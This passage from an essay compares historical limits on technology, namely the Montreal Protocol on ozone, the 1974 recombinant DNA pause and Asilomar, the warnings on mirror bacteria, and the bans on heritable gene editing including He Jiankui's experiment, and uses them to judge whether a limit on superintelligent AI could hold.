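Sunstein concludes that the problem was not a prisoner's dilemma and that there was "no incentive to defect". The EPA's figures don't quite prove this, because they leave out the case in which every other country cuts and the United States does not. Without that case, they can't show whether the United States would have gained by cheating on a treaty that others kept. They do show that it had good reason to start cutting even without a treaty.

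The figures also depend on projections to 2165, including over five million American deaths from skin cancer, and on a low discount rate, which gives distant deaths more weight. Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, argued that officials had greatly exaggerated the danger and that the costs were unnecessarily high. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of acting alone fiftyfold, they would still have exceeded the cost. A rough global estimate to 2060 puts the cost at $235 billion and the benefit to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, before counting any benefits to health.

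### Did DuPont lead or follow?

A government may not adopt a policy even when the country would gain a lot from it. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* criticizes Sunstein's approach, arguing that national totals of cost and benefit are a poor guide to what governments do. The objection has some force here, because the benefits of protecting ozone were spread over everyone, while a few chemical companies, the largest of which was DuPont, stood to lose a product.

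In the 1970s a senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". The company looked for substitutes while regulation seemed likely, then shelved most of that research around 1980, when it seemed less likely. In 1986 DuPont supported an international freeze. In early March 1988 its chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. The NASA panel reported later that month, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

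People who think the company led the way point to 1986, when it supported an international limit before the US government had settled its own position. European officials suspected a commercial motive because they thought American producers had secretly developed substitutes. Sunstein finds the reasons for the change unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, so he thinks public relations probably mattered, along with the prospect of selling new products in which American firms had an edge over foreign ones.

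The dates are consistent with DuPont following the science and the regulators, then seeing an advantage in a rule that also bound its competitors. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal everywhere. DuPont warned that without broad participation, production would move to countries outside the agreement. Companies had reason to develop substitutes because they faced the prospect of a limit, and having substitutes available made that limit easier to accept. ICI made the same calculation a little later, and by 1990 the European Community was pressing for the complete elimination of CFCs.

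### How the protocol made joining pay

Many countries had less to gain from limiting CFCs than the United States did. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, and poorer countries wanted refrigerators. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90% of the CFCs. A country that stayed out of the treaty could benefit from the restored ozone layer, keep using the cheap chemicals and perhaps attract the factories that member countries were closing.

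The protocol dealt with this first by restricting trade. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and the restrictions later extended to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains that these restrictions removed the competitive advantage of staying outside the protocol and took away part of non-members' market.

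The pressure to join grew with each new member. Suppose a country saves $2 million a year by staying out, and earns $10 million a year from exporting the affected goods evenly around the world. If members make up a tenth of the world market, the ban costs it $1 million a year and it stays out, but if they make up half, the ban costs it $5 million and it joins. In this example, each country does better outside when members' share is below one fifth and better inside when it is above, so the ban turns a free-rider problem into something like a stag hunt.

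The first countries to ratify did not have to bear the limit alone, because the protocol took effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption. By the time the limit applied to anyone, the market outside the protocol was already small.

Trade restrictions would have punished poor countries for a problem that rich ones had caused. The protocol therefore let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years before they had to halve it over the next ten. In 1990 the members added a fund to pay for developing countries' cuts. In November 2026 they agreed to give it $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million in unspent money carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

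The original cuts were too small to end the damage, but members had agreed on a procedure for tightening them as the evidence changed. They could speed up the schedule for a listed chemical without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with elimination by 2000. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit works on the same principle. The procedure also suited governments that doubted the science in 1987, since they could sign a modest limit and wait to see whether they needed a stricter one.

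Economists disagree about how much of the fall in emissions the treaty caused. Many countries cut their emissions earlier and further than it required, which suggests that they would have made most of the cuts anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, however, projects CFC production forward from its relationship with income between 1976 and 1988, and finds that the protocol required much lower production than countries would have chosen on their own. But most of those years came before the discovery of the ozone hole, which would have led some governments to act without a treaty, so the projection may overstate the treaty's effect. On the other hand, companies may have made some of the early cuts because they expected the treaty. The treaty probably mattered least for the United States and most for the countries that needed money or feared losing trade.

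### A breach, and how scientists found it

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. There has been cheating, including a black market in the 1990s. The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, which all members should have stopped producing by 2010.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012, although reported production was close to zero. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.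 Campaigners had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal workshops, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level. Nobody has fully explained the rest of the increase.

Exposure was enough to end the breach without any member imposing trade sanctions, probably because the Chinese government had little to gain from protecting a few foam makers. But the breach went on for about six years before scientists announced it, and locating it depended on having monitoring stations downwind.

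That monitoring is now in some danger. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warns that the ability to track ozone's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their November 2026 meeting, members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but did not agree on them. They also could not explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than reported emissions imply.

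The ozone layer is recovering slowly because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. The 2022 official assessment, summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

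The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather and quotes an estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

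The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, and this exemption is a bigger worry than the weather. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators expected only 0.5% of these chemicals to escape and their production to decline, but both assumptions proved wrong. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) reports that recovery will take about seven years longer if the leaks continue at current levels.

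### The five tests, and the comparison with AI

The ozone limit easily passes the test of ability, because companies were already making the chemicals. It also passes the test of choice, since CFCs worked very well and governments acted because of the harm. The limit has lasted almost forty years and survived a serious breach. Its net benefit looks large even on pessimistic assumptions, although one group of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, members agreed to phase down HFCs, and world production of them peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

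Temptation is the weakest of the five. CFCs and halons brought in billions of dollars, and Britain resisted the limit for years to protect its exports. But substitutes could do nearly everything the banned chemicals did, so nobody had to give up cooling, foam or spray cans. A limit on superintelligence would withhold the capability itself, and no substitute offers the same benefits without the danger. If safer kinds of AI could do most of what people want from superintelligence, the comparison would be closer, and their makers might support a limit as DuPont eventually did.

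The harm was also measurable, since instruments could show how much ozone had gone and doctors could estimate the cancers that would follow. The Americans acted in 1978 on theory alone, which is encouraging for anyone who wants limits on AI before a disaster, but the measure was cheap. Deep international cuts came only after the hole appeared, and the damage was gradual enough for governments to respond in time. Loss of control over an AI system might give no such warning. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because a secret training run releases no gas that a station in another country can pick up, and six years would be a very long time for a breach to go unnoticed.

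Trade restrictions may carry over better to AI, since developers depend on a chip supply that a few countries control. But the restrictions would have to overcome a much stronger motive for staying out of an agreement, because a government might fear that a rival with more advanced AI could defeat it in a war. Armed forces used halons to put out fires, but no government feared losing a war because a rival had more CFCs.

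## Genetic engineering in 1974: scientists pause their own work

Governments imposed the limit on CFCs, mostly against the manufacturers' wishes. In 1974 a group of biologists limited their own research before it had harmed anyone and without a law requiring them to.

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The method that worried biologists relied on an enzyme called EcoRI, which cuts DNA at particular places and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces with these ends will stick to each other, and another enzyme seals the join. A researcher can attach a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. The bacteria copy the gene each time they divide and may also produce the protein it codes for, such as insulin.

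In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*. These bacteria live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Mertz's instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the experiment might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). He telephoned Berg, who postponed the work that autumn. When Mertz found an easy way to make the combined DNA in 1972, she sterilised it instead of putting it into bacteria.

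Other scientists went ahead with less alarming genes. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) copied genes for antibiotic resistance in *E. coli*. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they then did the same with a frog gene. Scientists who heard about the first of these experiments at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg remembered his colleague Norton Zinder saying at the planning meeting that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do such experiments.

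### The letter and the meeting

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also wanted scientists to think carefully before putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop.

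The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that the risk was potential, not demonstrated, and that the delay would prevent some worthwhile research. They said it should end once someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

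About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They still had very little evidence about the hazards. When James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the pause, Maxine Singer asked what had changed in the past six months. The main new idea was biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The pause ended because people thought they could contain the organisms, although no one had shown them to be safe.

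On the last morning, a large majority agreed that work should proceed with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the organisers' statement as a whole. Cohen objected to approving a text before seeing its final wording.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched each kind of experiment to one of four levels of containment. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, they passed through air locks, showered on leaving and used bacteria that could grow only in the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

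The NIH adopted the provisional rules for federally supported laboratories the day after the meeting, and issued full guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment with three of biological containment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 might survive if all of it escaped. The rules therefore relied on physical barriers as well.

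Evidence that was missing at the time of the ban came later. In 1977, scientists at a conference in Falmouth concluded that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Biologists also discovered that genes in higher organisms contain interruptions, called introns, that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria generally could not use those genes in their natural form. The NIH began relaxing the rules substantially at the end of 1978.

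People at Asilomar had been frustrated that many of the answers they needed could come only from the experiments they were afraid to do. These later rules solved that problem because strict containment let researchers do most of those experiments. The NIH could then loosen the rules based on what they learned. The ozone treaty followed a similar procedure but used new evidence to tighten a limit.

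### Why the pause held

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that everyone observed the pause, although many scientists disliked it. He was not a neutral witness, and nobody inspected laboratories to check. But scientists would have struggled to benefit from cheating, because biologists get credit for discoveries by publishing them, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the breach.

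The field was also small, with only "a very tiny number" of people doing this work in the 1970s, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale said in an interview with Michigan Public (2025). They read the same journals, attended the same conferences and shared enzymes. Several of the scientists best placed to do the paused experiments had signed the letter.

Most of the American laboratories depended on NIH grants, which the agency could withhold. The NIH did not need to do so during the pause, since the letter was only a request, but anyone who ignored the letter would have been defying colleagues whose goodwill they needed for future funding. The agency's role became more formal once it adopted the Asilomar rules.

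The pause also required little sacrifice. It lasted seven months and covered a short list of experiments, so nobody had to give up molecular biology. People who thought the fears were absurd could wait and argue their case at the promised meeting. They would have had much more reason to break an indefinite ban on all recombinant DNA experiments.

The scientists were also protecting themselves. After a safety meeting in 1973, Berg had his laboratory staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40, which showed that they had already been exposed to the virus. None was ill, but a biologist who created a dangerous germ could expect to be among the first to catch it.

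The scientists also had a political motive. On the third evening at Asilomar, lawyers described the lawsuits that could follow an accident and suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson reports that this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement. Accepting modest limits was rational partly because someone else might otherwise have imposed stricter ones.

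### The race for priority and the race for insulin

Berg's laboratory had already lost a major discovery through caution. Mertz had the materials to be the first to clone a gene, and Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that her decision to stop gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity. Berg was upset when he learned that they and Morrow had overtaken his group. People usually have this kind of loss in mind when they say a rival will go ahead anyway, although the rivals in this case used genes that seemed less dangerous.

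Commercial pressure was only beginning. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. This broke no promise, because the pause did not cover patents and the experiments were already finished. But it embarrassed some colleagues, and Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety discussion. Most people at Asilomar did not know about the application.

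Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976, and several groups were soon racing to clone the gene for insulin. Under this pressure, researchers followed the rules less closely. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF cloned rat insulin genes using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi describes the initial use as a mistake, but the team kept using the clones after discovering the breach and destroyed them only later.

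The rules pushed Genentech toward a safer way to make insulin. Cloning the natural human gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Boyer preferred to avoid this, so Genentech had chemists build an insulin gene from scratch. The rules targeted unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, and a gene whose whole sequence the chemists had chosen did not raise the same fear. By September 1978 the company's bacteria were producing insulin.

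The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, but Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that private companies followed them voluntarily. That is encouraging, but the companies gave up little by complying, because the guidelines set out how to do the work and rarely forbade it.

### Were the fears exaggerated, and who should have decided?

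Imperiale and Casadevall think the fears were "greatly overstated". Berg came to the same view. After hundreds of millions of experiments, nobody had documented any harm to public health from the technology. The safety precautions can't fully explain this, because no harm appeared even after the NIH relaxed many of them.

Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, argued that nobody should judge Asilomar by what people learned later. He is right if the question is whether the scientists acted reasonably. In 1974 they did not know that the danger was small, and a few months' delay was a small sacrifice for some protection against a new infectious disease. But the net benefit of a limit also depends on what it prevented, and this one may have prevented no illness at all.

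The remaining benefit was public trust. Berg argued that scientists gained credibility by raising the alarm themselves, with reporters in the room, and so avoided restrictive national laws. Others could reply that the alarm made people want such laws. Disputes over the research broke out in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ann Arbor, Michigan, and members of Congress drafted bills, none of which passed. In a letter to a senator during this period, quoted in the magazine Distillations, Berg called the whole exercise "nightmarish and disastrous". His later account is much more positive, perhaps because by then he knew how it had ended.

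Another group of critics thought the scientists had no right to make the decision alone. The activist group Science for the People sent the Asilomar meeting an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, and asking that the pause continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and the question of who would control the research, but left him out.

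David Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and military uses. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), said the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Berg answered that those uses were still far away, while scientists were planning to do the risky experiments immediately.

The three-day Asilomar meeting probably would not have agreed on laboratory rules if it had also tried to settle eugenics and germ warfare. But its narrow agenda meant that it limited accidents and did nothing about deliberate misuse, so it is poor evidence that scientists can restrain their own governments. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves, more than any particular rule.

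About 300 people returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the organisers invited a more varied group than the first meeting had and discussed some of the subjects it had avoided, including biological weapons. The meeting did not produce a joint statement, which Bossu (2025) counts as a failure in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*. Imperiale now believes that researchers should not make such decisions alone. He also doubts that a meeting like the original could happen again, because the tools have become cheap and many more people have them. Berg doubted the model would work for later disputes because people had money at stake or disagreed about basic values.

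### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to limit a technology much earlier. Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would be a cell made with the opposite forms throughout.

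In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making a mirror cell, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. They argued that immune systems might not work against such a cell and that it would have no natural predators, so an escape could do enormous harm. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, an account of Japanese meetings on the subject, they estimated that people might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years and said nobody should unless new data dispelled the concern. Several of them had been working toward mirror life before they changed their minds.

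Some immunologists had doubts about the warning. One of them, Perrin, thought it said too little about how the immune system might respond and which drugs might help, according to AAI (2025), the news service of the American Association of Immunologists. *Microbial Primer*, an October 2026 introduction to mirror bacteria, agrees that much is uncertain but says the apparent dangers are a reason to avoid direct experiments. It suggests studying the risk indirectly, such as by testing how ordinary bacteria cope with mirror-image nutrients. Researchers can therefore gather some of the evidence on whether to lift this limit without making the organism. They could do this less easily in 1974.

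The group that issued the warning set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to organise discussions. The Institut Pasteur, the US National Academies and the University of Manchester have also held meetings or talks, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The article reports that several American funders will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, or have told researchers to avoid work that would make it possible. The group that issued the warning does not believe anyone is currently trying to create mirror life.

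Governments have moved more slowly. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which it hoped would lead to stronger government action. A year later, *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, which proposes a way to detect mirror organisms, described governments as considering the hazard. The limit so far appears to depend mainly on scientists' opinions and funders' decisions.

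Refusing to build mirror bacteria gives up little. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that enthusiasts once hoped for industrial microbes that no virus could infect. But new medicines made from individual mirror molecules are a nearer prospect, and they don't require a living mirror cell. In the payoff table for two rivals, suppose a disaster would be a thousand times as bad as success would be good. If one rival refuses, the other does better by refusing too whenever the risk of disaster is above about 0.1%.

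Deciding which research to forbid is more difficult. Research on useful mirror molecules may also supply some of the parts for a mirror cell. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing the creation of such a cell is proving harder than one might expect, though nearly everyone agrees on the goal. Anyone who wants to permit useful AI but forbid superintelligence has a similar problem, with far more money in the permitted work.

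### How the two limits do on the five tests

| | The 1974 pause and the rules that followed | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Strong for scientists, then for companies | Weak |
| Ability | Yes | Not yet |
| Choice | Yes | Yes, though building one is also very hard |
| Durability | No known breach in seven months; at least one of the later rules | Less than two years, with little pressure |
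| Net benefit | Probably positive, but disputed | Large if the warning is right, and a small cost if it is wrong |

The 1974 pause clearly passes the tests of ability and choice. It is weaker on durability, because a seven-month pause is little evidence that people would hold back for years while rivals got rich. The rules that followed lasted longer, but mostly because they let the work continue. The case supports a short, specific pause with a plan for ending it much better than it supports a ban.

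Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of the NIH, and they can use a new capability without publishing how they made it. A company could therefore benefit from secretly breaking a pause, whereas a biologist who wanted credit had to publish. A pause on AI would need another way to expose breaches. It would also need a credible way to learn whether it was safe to continue, because researchers could observe how *E. coli* behaved in a contained laboratory, but the danger from a superintelligence might not show up in a weaker system.

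Mirror bacteria fail the test of ability and nearly fail the test of temptation, so the current restraint doesn't prove that people can resist something valuable. It does show that researchers can abandon a goal they were pursuing after someone explains the danger. Restraint will be harder if the parts become cheap enough for many laboratories to attempt a mirror cell, including some that never agreed to the limit.

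## Heritable gene editing: a limit on a cheap technique with many possible users

Editing the genes of future children, unlike making a mirror bacterium, is already possible, at least crudely. A scientist in China broke the limit on it in 2018.

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, finds a particular DNA sequence in a cell and cuts it. Scientists then try to get the cell to repair the cut in a way that disables or corrects a gene. Doctors already treat patients this way. In 2023 American regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). These treatments alter somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, so the patient's children should not inherit the changes. Heritable editing alters an embryo at its earliest stage. If the edit works, every cell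 carries the change, including those that later make eggs or sperm, so the resulting person can pass it on.

Parents might want embryo editing because one injection in a laboratory dish could replace a treatment that now costs millions of dollars. Lucas Harrington, co-founder of the embryo-editing company Preventive, thinks the price could one day fall to between $2,000 and $5,000 per cycle, a reporter told the radio station KQED. Fertility clinics already have the customers, since in vitro fertilisation (IVF) led to about 96,000 American births in 2023. Governments might want the prestige. When news broke of the gene-edited births in China, the Communist Party's *People's Daily* at first called them a historic breakthrough in preventing disease.

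Parents could also face competitive pressure. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that many would probably edit their children reluctantly, because others were doing it. If parents wanted their children to be taller than others, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma with millions of players, in which every family could end up paying for the procedure and none would gain.

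### The rules

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by one of the survey's authors, explains that 75 of them prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. The other 31 had no clear rule. Fortune (2025) still counted 70 countries with a ban or funding restriction. Eleven of the surveyed countries expressly allowed laboratory research on embryos that will not be implanted.

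The American ban is a short clause in the annual budget. A company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new treatment on people, and can normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The clause forbids the FDA from acknowledging any application involving an embryo "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification" (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025). The law treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never start.

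Congress has to renew the clause every year and has done so for about a decade. NPR (2025) reported that some observers expected the Trump administration to loosen the rules. But the budget bill that the House passed in June 2026 keeps the clause, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz et al., 2026).

Private licensing is another barrier. The Broad Institute, a Massachusetts research centre that licenses several CRISPR tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit heritable editing in people. A company would need a licence to use the tools, but non-profit laboratories can use them for internal research without one.

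No worldwide treaty covers heritable gene editing. The World Health Organization published a voluntary framework in 2021 and planned to review it within three years, but had published no assessment by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*. Scientific bodies have mostly said it is too early to use the technique, and few have wanted a permanent ban.

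### He Jiankui's experiment

In 2017, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen began recruiting couples through an AIDS support group in Beijing. In each couple, the man had HIV and the woman did not. He offered them free IVF, which was hard for them to get elsewhere because Chinese rules reportedly kept men with HIV from using it to have children.

He Jiankui's team fertilised the women's eggs and used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A few people naturally have a mutation in this gene that may protect them from infection. The team made a different mutation that was supposed to have the same effect. By his own account, the twin girls who resulted had both working and disabled copies of the gene. Some strains of HIV also use another protein, so the girls may have gained no protection.

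The twins were born in October 2018. He Jiankui planned to reveal the experiment at an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong the next month, but on 25 November *MIT Technology Review* reported it first, using documents he had submitted to China's public register of clinical trials. He Jiankui posted five videos about the twins on YouTube the same day. At the summit he disclosed a second pregnancy, which led to the birth of a third edited child in 2019.

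Within about a day of the news, 122 Chinese scientists had denounced the experiment as "crazy", and the authorities suspended his research on 29 November. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The court found that the group had forged ethics documents, sent other people to take medical tests in the parents' place, and misled the doctors who implanted the embryos.

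Chinese regulations already prohibited what He Jiankui did, but the court had to convict him of a more general offence. In 2020 China's legislature made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo in a person or an animal, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports. In serious cases the sentence can be seven years. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and has returned to gene editing research without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025).

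Critics abroad disagreed about what should happen next. The summit's organisers called the experiment irresponsible and the risks too great for trials, but also said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" toward such trials. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that some prominent scientists, including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, then called in *Nature* for a moratorium.

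### Did the limit fail?

The limit on heritable gene editing failed to prevent He Jiankui's experiment. Forged paperwork got it past the ethics review, the university said it had known nothing, and no inspector discovered the pregnancies. The public found out because he wanted recognition and had registered the trial himself, whereas a scientist who only wanted to be paid could have kept quiet.

The limit worked better as a deterrent. No further birth has come to light in the seven years since the third child. If 100 teams could edit and implant an embryo, and each had a 1% chance of producing a child in any given year, the chance of seven years without a birth would be about one in a thousand. So either capable teams are extremely reluctant, or there are far fewer than 100 of them, or some births are secret. I suspect reluctance is the main reason, but fear of prison is only one cause of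 it. Teams also hold back because the procedure is still unreliable and most families have a better option.

Whether the limit counts as a success after one breach in all that time depends on how much harm a breach does. This breach endangered three children and perhaps their descendants, which is serious but limited, and governments could punish the people responsible and tighten the law afterwards.

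### The companies and the proposed moratorium

From 2025, the pressure on this limit came from start-ups. That August, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR about Manhattan Project, the first company to announce publicly that it planned to work toward gene-edited babies. It later became Manhattan Genomics, and closed in March 2026 because of what Tie called "co-founder conflict". She immediately started another company, Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States, within the law and under independent ethical oversight. According to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026), it was still testing its methods on cells in late September.

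Preventive has raised more money, $30 million according to Fortune, from investors including Brian Armstrong, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Preventive says its purpose is to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating diseases. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, has been raising money for work that could include enhancing desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025).

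Some of these companies have looked for ways around the American ban. Preventive has considered the United Arab Emirates. The reporter interviewed by KQED said embryo editing is legal there, though this may only mean that no law forbids it. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. According to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a critical article from the Center for Genetics and Society, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which are meant to give patients access to experimental treatments.

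The title of a Guardian profile, *'There is no way to stop this'* (Kleeman, 2026), suggests that Tie's case also rests on the claim that heritable gene editing is inevitable. Her own companies are poor evidence for that so far, because they have not gone beyond laboratory research and the current one has promised to obey the rules it wants to change.

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable gene editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November, citing commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal. The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*). The organisations also gave up little by making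 it, because their members mostly treat existing patients and another scandal over gene-edited babies could turn the public against that work too.

Japan has gone further. Its guidelines had prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no penalties, JST (2025) reported. In July 2026 its parliament made implanting them a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited “Designer Babies”* (2026).

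### Whom the ban hurts, and whom it protects

The best argument against the ban is that some couples cannot have a healthy child who is genetically their own without gene editing. Most people who carry a disease gene can already use IVF and have doctors test the embryos and implant a healthy one. This doesn't work if both parents have sickle cell disease, for instance, because neither has a healthy copy of the gene to pass on.

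Such couples are rare. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic diseases, described in Undark, estimated that these couples account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. A 2020 report by American and British scientific academies estimated that India might have up to 200 couples certain to pass on beta thalassemia, another blood disease, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands whose embryos would all have sickle cell disease. Such couples may become more common as treatments improve, because patients whose somatic cells doctors have edited can live longer and have families but can still pass on the mutation, a problem raised in KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*.

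Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with these couples and later consider people who produce few embryos. If each embryo has a 50 percent chance of inheriting a disease, a couple with only two embryos has a one-in-four chance that both are affected. Editing might spare them more rounds of IVF. But the leading methods inject CRISPR before an embryo is old enough to test, so doctors would have to edit the healthy embryos as well.

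The argument for the ban starts with safety. CRISPR can cut in the wrong place, and it often edits some cells of an embryo differently from others, a problem called mosaicism. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If 10% of an embryo's cells contain a dangerous error and doctors test five at random, there is a 59% chance that none of the five contains it. Newer tools that avoid cutting through both strands of DNA make fewer mistakes but have not solved the problem. In June 2026 *Chemical & Engineering News* reported that one of them, base editing, had fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others, according to ISCT, one of the societies behind the moratorium.

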